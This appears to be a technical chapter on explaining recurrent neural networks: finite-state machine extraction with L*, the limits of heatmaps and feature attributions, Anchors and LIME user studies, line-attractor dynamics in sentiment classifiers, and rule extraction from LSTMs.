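Weiss and colleagues found the mistakes while trying to extract a finite-state machine from the network. Extraction starts from a trained network and looks for a machine that behaves the same way, whereas Hao had built an LSTM by hand to simulate such a machine. If extraction succeeds, the machine explains the network in general, because one can follow its states through any string.

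The extraction uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It works as follows:

1. L\* chooses short strings and runs the network on each to see whether it accepts them. These are membership queries.
2. L\* proposes the smallest machine that agrees with all the answers so far.
3. Another program compares the proposed machine with the network. This is an equivalence query.
4. If the program finds a string on which the two disagree, called a counterexample, L\* adds it to its records and returns to step 1. If it finds none, the extraction ends.

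Comparing the network with the proposed machine is the hard part, because a hidden state can take infinitely many values. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as a single state, which gives a rough finite-state version of the network called an abstraction. The program then feeds the same characters to the abstraction and the proposed machine, and records which region matches which state of the machine.

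Suppose a network should accept any string that contains an @. The proposed machine has two states, "no @ yet" and "@ seen", and the abstraction starts with only one region. The empty string leaves the machine in "no @ yet" and the string `@` moves it to "@ seen", but both strings lead to the same region. The machine and the abstraction are therefore inconsistent, so at least one of them does not describe the network correctly.

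To find out which, the program looks for an ending that would make the machine accept one of the two strings and reject the other. Here the machine already rejects the empty string and accepts `@`, so no ending is needed and the program runs the network on both strings as they are. If the network classifies both strings as the machine does, the region was too coarse, and a classifier splits it with a boundary between the two hidden states. If the network classifies either string differently, that string is a counterexample.

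Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. L\* also adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so a large machine reflects complicated behaviour in the network. These are the strings from the e-mail extraction:

| String | Seconds to find | Network | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0@m.com` | given at the start | accept | accept |
| `@@y.net` | 2.9 | reject | reject |
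| `25.net` | 1.6 | accept | reject |
| `5x.nem` | 2.3 | accept | reject |
| `0ch.nom` | 8.0 | reject | reject |
| `9s.not` | 3.3 | reject | reject |
| `2hs.net` | 3.6 | accept | reject |
| `@cp.net` | 4.4 | reject | reject |

A counterexample always reveals a mistake in the proposed machine, but not always one in the network. The network was right about four of the seven strings the program found. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no counterexamples, which is unsurprising, since a random string has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ending in `.com` or `.net`.

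The extraction did not produce a general account of this network. After 178 seconds, L\* produced a 134-state machine with close to random accuracy on the training strings, and it reached the 400-second limit during the next revision. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

### Where extraction works

Extraction works much better when the network has learned a simple rule. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) trained 180 networks on 30 randomly generated rules, each defined by a machine with five or ten states and an alphabet of three or five characters. In every setting where the networks had perfect test scores, the extracted machines agreed with them on all the strings sampled, including strings of 1,000 characters.

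In 2017, Weiss and colleagues found a fault like the e-mail network's in an LSTM they had trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed exactly the machine for the intended rule. The comparison with the network rejected this machine 85 seconds later, because the network accepted `aca11`, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

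If an extraction ends without finding a counterexample, the machine and the abstraction agree, but both could be wrong about the network. To avoid stopping too soon, Weiss and colleagues make the first split of the hidden states large, into as many as 1,024 regions, and check some extra strings. Without these precautions, extraction from LSTMs with 500 hidden units and ten-state rules gave machines with an average of 1.7 states, which agreed with the networks only about 55% of the time. With them, the machines had ten states and agreed completely.

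The method also needs a small alphabet because L\* becomes too slow with a large one, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. The e-mail task uses only 38 characters, whereas a film-review classifier can have a vocabulary of thousands of words. Sensor readings have no alphabet until someone divides them into ranges. Some LSTMs can also count, which a finite-state machine can do only up to a fixed limit.

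Even so, this was a large improvement on methods that fix the regions in advance. Splitting each hidden unit's range in half gives $2^{50}$ regions for a network with 50 units, far too many to explore. Grouping similar hidden states into clusters avoids this problem, but on the e-mail network it produced a machine that rejected every string.

Later methods added statistical guarantees. Mayr and Yovine replaced the abstraction with random sampling, and Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, built on their approach. Ghosh and Neider's method describes the network only on a class of strings that the user chooses, and it returns a logical formula instead of a machine, such as "every *a* is immediately followed by *b*". The method accepts its $i$-th proposal if the formula is right about the network on

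$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta) \right\rceil$$

random strings. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 369 strings for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. If the method finds a formula that passes, there is at least a 95% chance that the formula is wrong on less than 1% of strings from the same source.

The guarantee depends heavily on where the test strings come from. If they were uniformly random, the rule "reject everything" would almost certainly pass, because nearly all such strings are invalid and the network rejects them. The user would need to sample strings that look like addresses, which requires some idea of where the network might go wrong.

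### From heatmaps to a rule

Weiss and colleagues did not make heatmaps of the e-mail network's decisions. Suppose someone had made a perfectly faithful one for each of the 2,000 test strings, and that the @ scored highly in every valid address. It would be natural to conclude that the network accepts only strings with an @, but `25.net` shows that this is false. The conclusion needs three premises:

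1. The scores accurately describe what the network computed for each test string.
2. A high score for the @ means that the network would have rejected the address without it.
3. What is true of the test addresses is also true of strings that nobody tested.

Faithfulness provides only the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on the method. A high gradient, for example, doesn't measure the effect of removing a character.

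Even faithful scores for the test strings can't establish the third premise. A deletion test provides slightly more evidence because it creates new strings. Deleting the @ from `2@5.net` gives `25.net`, so the test would have exposed the mistake if the test strings had included that very short address. But it covers only strings that are one deletion away from the original test strings. Stronger evidence requires a deliberate search for counterexamples or an analysis of how the network's memory works.

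### Explanations that state their range

Part of the problem is that a heatmap doesn't show which other inputs its scores apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) calls this range the explanation's coverage. In the paper's example, an LSTM rated the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader might wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in a review containing "not good".

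Their alternative is a rule, called an anchor. Here the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the LSTM will almost always predict "positive". For a rule $A$ and random variations $\mathbf{z}$ of the sentence $\mathbf{x}$, they define

$$\text{precision} = P\big(f(\mathbf{z}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \mid A \text{ holds for } \mathbf{z}\big), \qquad \text{coverage} = P\big(A \text{ holds for } \mathbf{z}\big),$$

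where $f$ is the predicted class. The algorithm adds words to a rule until it is confident that the precision is at least 95%, and it prefers the rule with the highest coverage. A rule that lists every word of the sentence always has perfect precision, but it applies to almost nothing else.

The variations come from replacing the sentence's other words with similar ones, so the 95% applies to sentences much like the original. It doesn't necessarily apply to other reviews that contain those two words, such as "not funny, just bad".

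Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict the decisions of classifiers. Two of the classifiers used personal records, one to predict whether someone had a high income and the other whether a released prisoner would reoffend. Participants could answer "I don't know".

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: correct when answered |
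|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

The anchors mainly helped people recognise when not to answer. After seeing one anchor for the income classifier, participants made no mistakes but answered fewer than half the cases. After one LIME explanation, they got roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong. The anchor is better if a wrong prediction would do serious harm, but it leaves the user without a prediction in more than half the cases. On reoffending, participants were as accurate after one LIME explanation as after one anchor and answered more than twice as many cases, but a second LIME explanation made them less accurate.

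### Predicting an LSTM

Neither of those tasks involved classifying text. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of two models: a text classifier, which was a bidirectional LSTM with 81% accuracy on sentences from film reviews, and a network that predicted income. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the network's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's decision, and predicted its decision on an altered version of the input. They then predicted again after seeing an explanation of the original decision.

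This design isolates the effect of the explanations, because participants saw the same examples before and after them. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions by the network, so that knowing the right answer to the task would not help participants predict what the network decided. Participants had to answer every question.

On film reviews, participants were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point and anchors by 1.7, but none of the five kinds of explanation, including one that combined all the methods, produced a statistically significant gain. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). The only other significant result was a 9.5-point gain in the counterfactual test, across both datasets, from a network that explained each decision by showing a similar known case (p = 0.032).

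These results are weak evidence either that explanations help or that they don't. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so about one would reach significance by chance if no explanation helped. But the margin of error for LIME on film reviews was 9.6 points either way, so the study can't rule out a useful gain. Anchors may have done worse than in the 2018 study because participants could no longer decline to answer.

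A LIME explanation of one review's rating can fail to help a reader predict how the model will rate an altered version. The LSTM gave a positive rating to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" and a negative rating to the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". LIME's list for the original included the three words that changed, but their weights were all below 0.04, so a reader had no reason to expect a different rating. After seeing explanations, participants made only 7 correct predictions out of 13.

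Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them. LIME got the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although it barely improved participants' predictions. Across methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they had rated more highly.

Researchers have since used language models in place of human participants, which is cheaper. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanations. When they do, a good score doesn't show that the explanation helped.

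### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Some attribution methods can't reliably show even whether raising one feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

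The problem appears even in models with one feature. Suppose the baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 1. One model returns $x$, and the other returns $4x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $3 - 2x$ after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

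The theorem covers any procedure that uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours near the input. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the procedure's lowest chances of being right over all models with the first and the second behaviour. Then

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores also gives a total of 1. The result holds if the feature varies continuously around the input, at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and the possible models include ones that combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the last condition.

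This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks, none of them recurrent, on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

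The scores can still be correct, as in the example, where 1 is the correct share of the output for both models. But the theorem shows that, without other knowledge of the network, they can't be used to infer what a nearby change would do. This limit is stronger than Han and colleagues' "no free lunch theorem", which shows that an explanation must fail somewhere, but not that it can fail right next to the input.

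For recurrent networks, the theorem applies most directly to continuous inputs such as sensor readings. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A character that is either present or deleted has only two possible values, so the theorem does not show whether scores can predict the effect of deleting it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which affects even very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring whole groups of features can avoid the problem.

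Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves several options open. All the methods they consider are reliable if the model is linear, and a plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, a user can run the network on many nearby inputs and check how the output changes. If the network has ten features and its output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with more than 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%.

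The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so this approach soon becomes impractical for long sequences. The search that found `25.net` also runs the network on new inputs, but it uses the hidden states to choose them.

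## A sentiment network explained as a whole

Extracting a finite-state machine works best if a network's memory moves between a few separate states. A network that classifies the sentiment of reviews may instead keep a running total, which can take any value. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports such a total and uses it to explain the network as a whole, without heatmaps.

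They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using Yelp reviews of businesses, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford treebank. In an LSTM trained on Yelp, the values of individual units looked chaotic, but two or three directions in the space of hidden states accounted for about 90% of the variation.

### Finding the line

The method starts by looking for slow points, which are hidden states that barely change when the network reads an empty input. Let $F(h, x)$ be the state that follows $h$ after input $x$, and $N$ the number of entries in the state. The search minimises

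$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\|h - F(h, 0)\|^2,$$

starting from many states that the network visits while reading reviews. Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. These points lay along a curve.

Near a slow point $h^*$, a linear formula approximates the network. If $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from $h^*$ after step $t$, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t .$$

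The two matrices hold the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the old state and the input. The eigenvalues of $J^{\text{rec}}$ determine what the network keeps. At each step, the network retains a fraction $|\lambda|$ of the content along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so 37% remains after $\tau = 1/\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|$ words.

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest-decaying direction had a time constant $\tau$ of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had a $\tau$ of about 100. An average review has 175 words, so by the end of one, about 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction and about 17% along each of the next two. The effect fades faster along the other directions.

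The slowest direction runs along the curve of slow points, and the readout measures the position on that curve. Positive words push the state one way along the curve, negative words push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. This curve is called a line attractor because states off the line return to it and states on it stay almost where they are. A small early push along the line leaves a lasting shift, so the gradient does not vanish, unlike in the one-unit network that remembered only a sign, where the state settled at one of two values.

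The network therefore mostly counts positive and negative words. If the linear formula were exact at every point on the line, gradient times input would give a word nearly the same score in every review, and a list of these scores would explain the network as a whole. Generalising from heatmaps takes more than such a list only because the network departs from a simple sum.

### How much the line reproduces

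The linear formula's prediction of the next state was off by about 10%. Over many steps these errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified whole reviews "much worse" than the original, though Maheswaranathan and colleagues give no figure. A linear model trained from scratch did only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so they attribute the poor performance to accumulated errors rather than the limits of linear models. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the formula cannot replace the LSTM, even though it describes the LSTM's memory.

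A bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, was 93.4% accurate on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB, it was 88.5% accurate, higher than all four recurrent networks. This is indirect evidence that counting explains most of the recurrent networks' performance. However, models with similar accuracy can make different decisions, since two classifiers that each get 5% of reviews wrong can disagree on up to 10%.

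### How long "not" lasts

Counting words can't fully explain how accurately recurrent networks classify Yelp reviews. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the test reviews. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4 percentage points, to around the level of a bag-of-words model.

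To find out how the GRU used word order, they looked for words that changed its response to the next word. They measured that response with the matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$, comparing it before and after each of the 10,000 most common words. Most words changed it very little. The exceptions included "not", "never" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "two" and "poisoning".

These modifier words push the hidden state off the line, which changes the effect of the next word. The state then drifts back to the line over 5 to 10 words. Two directions account for 96% of the variation among these pushes, which fade with an average time constant $\tau$ of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

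Maheswaranathan and Sussillo summarise each modifier $m$ in what they call a barcode. For a following word $x$, it gives

$$\text{barcode}_m(x) = w^\top\big(J^{\text{inp}}_{m} - J^{\text{inp}}_{*}\big)\,x ,$$

where $w$ is the readout, $J^{\text{inp}}_{m}$ applies just after the modifier and $J^{\text{inp}}_{*}$ applies on the line. They computed it for 100 favourable and 100 hostile words. The barcode for "not" lowers the contribution of favourable words and raises that of hostile ones. The barcode for "the" is close to zero throughout.

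A heatmap of "not good" has only two scores, which don't show how the network would score a longer phrase. Suppose, as in the LIME example, that "good" adds 1.0 on its own and that a "not" just before it changes its contribution by −1.6. If this change fades with a $\tau$ of 4.3 words, "good" contributes 0.37 when four neutral words separate it from "not", and 0.84 when ten do. The barcode gives a similar prediction for "great" or "awful" after "not". It could also reveal a failure like that of the Stanford treebank network, which mostly ignored the negation of hostile words, because the barcode would be near zero for those words.

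Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested their account by removing, at every step, the part of the GRU's hidden state that lay in the three main modifier directions. Accuracy fell as much as it had after shuffling, while removing three random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the GRU handles context through these modifier directions.

They also found that the GRU gives extra weight to the beginning and end of every review. Its starting state is off the line, where it acts like the word "extremely", so the opening words count for more. A word's effect is also larger at first than later, and the review ends before the effect of the closing words can fade. Removing these two effects lowered accuracy by only 0.17 and 0.05 percentage points. A heatmap with strong colours at both ends of a review could be faithful, but it wouldn't show that the pattern holds for every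 review.

Adding these findings to a bag-of-words model raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The expanded model includes 400 modifier words whose influence fades exponentially, and special weights for the start and end of the text.

This shows that the mechanism is useful for the task, but not that the new model makes decisions the way the GRU does, because the researchers trained it on the correct labels rather than the GRU's decisions. The new model scored 90.75% on IMDB and the GRU scored 89.63%, so the new model can't be an exact copy of the GRU on that dataset.

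### Reduced descriptions need tests too

The same analysis works with more than two classes. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that when networks sort news into three topics, their totals lie on a triangle instead of a line. With $N$ unordered topics, the shape has $N-1$ dimensions, because only the differences between the totals matter. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) draws on this result to study networks that identify what a user wants.

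However, a line attractor is not the only possible solution to a task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports networks whose activity does not run along slow points, on a task where earlier studies had consistently found line attractors. Anyone explaining a particular network therefore has to check whether it has a line attractor.

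The method also depends on a subjective threshold for what counts as a slow point, as Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They add that the linear formula is valid around true fixed points but not around merely slow ones. They re-examined a well-known 100-unit network that makes simple decisions and replaced its line attractor with a curve and an equation for movement along it. With one input held constant, this reduced model followed the full network's path with an average error of about 3%.

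Retaining most of the variation in a network's activity is a poor test of a reduced description. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to find a reward by using their speed to track their position. The four main directions of activity were enough to track position, but the networks needed 15 to get more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 to do so at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth direction explained only 4.1% of the variation, yet holding it fixed cut performance by 93% on trials without a cue.

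The sentiment GRU is a milder example. Its two main directions contain the line but not the sideways movements that "not" causes, so a description based only on those two directions would miss negation.

### Picking reviews to represent a network

Analysing the dynamics requires access to the network's weights and considerable expertise. Combining many local explanations is a simpler way to explain the network as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME together with a procedure for this, SP-LIME, which chooses a few explanations for a person to read.

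Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute LIME weight of word $j$ in text $i$. The importance of a word is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, and a set $V$ of explanations has coverage

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j .$$

SP-LIME repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most. This reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

In one test, people without machine-learning expertise chose between the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a cleaned-up version. They chose correctly more often when shown explanations selected by SP-LIME than when shown random ones. In another test, they marked words that the faulty classifier should ignore. After three rounds, about eleven minutes in total, they had removed about 200 words, and the classifier did much better on new web pages.

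None of these classifiers was recurrent, and SP-LIME has a weakness that is more serious when word order matters. Suppose "good" has a weight of 0.5 in one review and −0.5 in another, where it follows "not". SP-LIME uses the absolute values of the weights, so once it has selected the first review, it counts "good" as covered and gains nothing from showing the word again in the second. The reader may never see that the word's effect can reverse. Even with a better selection, the reader would still have to work out the rule from the examples.

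### Phrase rules from an LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turned attributions into explicit rules. They scored each word by its contribution to the LSTM's cell state, as reduced by the later forget gates. They then searched for phrases of up to five words that consistently favoured one class, averaging each phrase's contribution over all its occurrences. The resulting classifier checks the phrases in ranked order and returns the class of the first one that appears in the review.

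| Classifier | Yelp | Stanford treebank |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules from cell scores with forget gates | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Rules from cell scores without forget gates | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

The accuracies show roughly how well the best Yelp rules imitate the LSTM. With two classes, classifiers that are 95.3% and 86.5% accurate must disagree on between 8.8% and 18.2% of reviews, so the rules are a useful summary of the LSTM but can't replace it.

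Many of the rules' errors occur because a phrase's meaning depends on its context. "Gets the job done" is a reasonable sign of a favourable review, but it appeared in a negative one, describing "a sleepy afternoon rental". The rules also classified a positive review as negative because it contained the word "mess", although the reviewer had called the film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM classified both reviews correctly.

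The way the rules combine evidence probably lowers their accuracy too. A bag-of-words model, which uses no phrases, scored over 93% on Yelp reviews in the later studies. It adds up the evidence from all the words, as the line attractor does, whereas the rule classifier ignores everything after its first match.

### A default that is in no word

Combining attributions worked better in a study of grammar. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) applied a generalised version of contextual decomposition to an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. Their sentences, such as "The boys near the car greet", followed fixed templates, so they could average the scores at each word position. They could also compute a separate score for the constants $b$ in the LSTM's equations, which are the same for every sentence.

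Plural verbs depended mainly on the plural subject, while singular verbs depended surprisingly little on theirs. To see where the rest of the score came from, the researchers predicted the verb's number first from the constants' share of the score alone, and then from a score that left out every interaction with the constants.

| Sentences | Full network | Constants only | Without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
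| Singular subject | 100% | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| Plural subject | 100% | 32.7% | 100% |
| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 87.2% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 92.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural one only when the sentence contains evidence for it. Training frequency doesn't explain this, because the plural verbs in the test were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

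The network defaulted to masculine pronouns. It ranked "he" above "she" only 1.2% of the time when a sentence mentioned two people who were clearly women, but 84.6% of the time when the sentence mentioned two people in stereotypically female jobs.

A heatmap over the words of a single sentence could not show such a default, because the default lies in the weights. Jumelet and colleagues found it by comparing sentence types that differed in one respect and by giving the constants their own score. Their evidence depends on contextual decomposition, since they removed parts of the scores rather than parts of the running network. Without the constants, accuracy on singular subjects was 69.7%, but it was 7.7% in an earlier version of the calculation, which always counted the constants first when dividing up a gate. Both versions showed the default, but its apparent strength differed between them.

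### Do averaged scores lose the dependencies?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that averaged scores can't give a faithful general account of a time-series model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A general account should show which inputs a forecast depends on directly, meaning that they still matter once all the other inputs are known.
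2. The values in a time series predict one another, so an early value can be related to the forecast only through a later one.
3. Standard scores either mix direct and indirect effects or depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur in the data.
4. A map of dependencies drawn from the averages of these scores can therefore be wrong.

The main example has two time steps, with $x_2$ equal to $x_1$ plus noise. One model forecasts $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, while the other forecasts $x_2 - 2x_1$. Suppose we score $x_1$ by the average size of the change in the expected forecast when we learn only $x_1$. Learning that $x_1$ is one unit above average raises the first model's expected forecast by 1 and lowers the second's by 1, so both models get the same score.

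The calculation is correct, but it does not apply to every standard method. In the paper's own experiment, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP gave $x_1$ a score of 0.00 for a model that ignored it and a positive score for one that used it. Yet according to the paper's theorem, both marginal and conditional Shapley values give credit to the ignored input. Only conditional values do, as in the example of the payment's country and currency.

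Another premise is that two models must get the same attributions if they agree on all realistic data. Suppose $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and a model computes $x_2 + (x_2 - x_1)$. Its forecast is then always $x_2$, so the paper counts any credit for $x_1$ as an error. But the model does use $x_1$, and its forecast would no longer equal $x_2$ if a faulty sensor made the two values differ. A general account should predict that change. The paper's definition of a direct dependency also fails in this case. Each value determines the other, so neither matters once the other is known, and by that definition the forecast would depend directly on neither.

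As a remedy, the paper proposes a table with one number for each input variable, time step and forecast variable, averaged over the data. Positive and negative effects can still cancel in this average. For a network with a single output, such as a sentiment score, the table has the same shape as a heatmap. Unlike a barcode, it therefore can't record that "not" changes the effect of "good". The paper leaves open how to compute suitable numbers, and its experiments use only two-step linear functions, not recurrent networks.

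Averaging one score per input hides how inputs act together, as LIME's single score for "good" did. Jumelet and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging within each sentence type and comparing the results. *Regional Explanations* (2026) aims to find such groups automatically by dividing the inputs into regions where the model behaves the same way.
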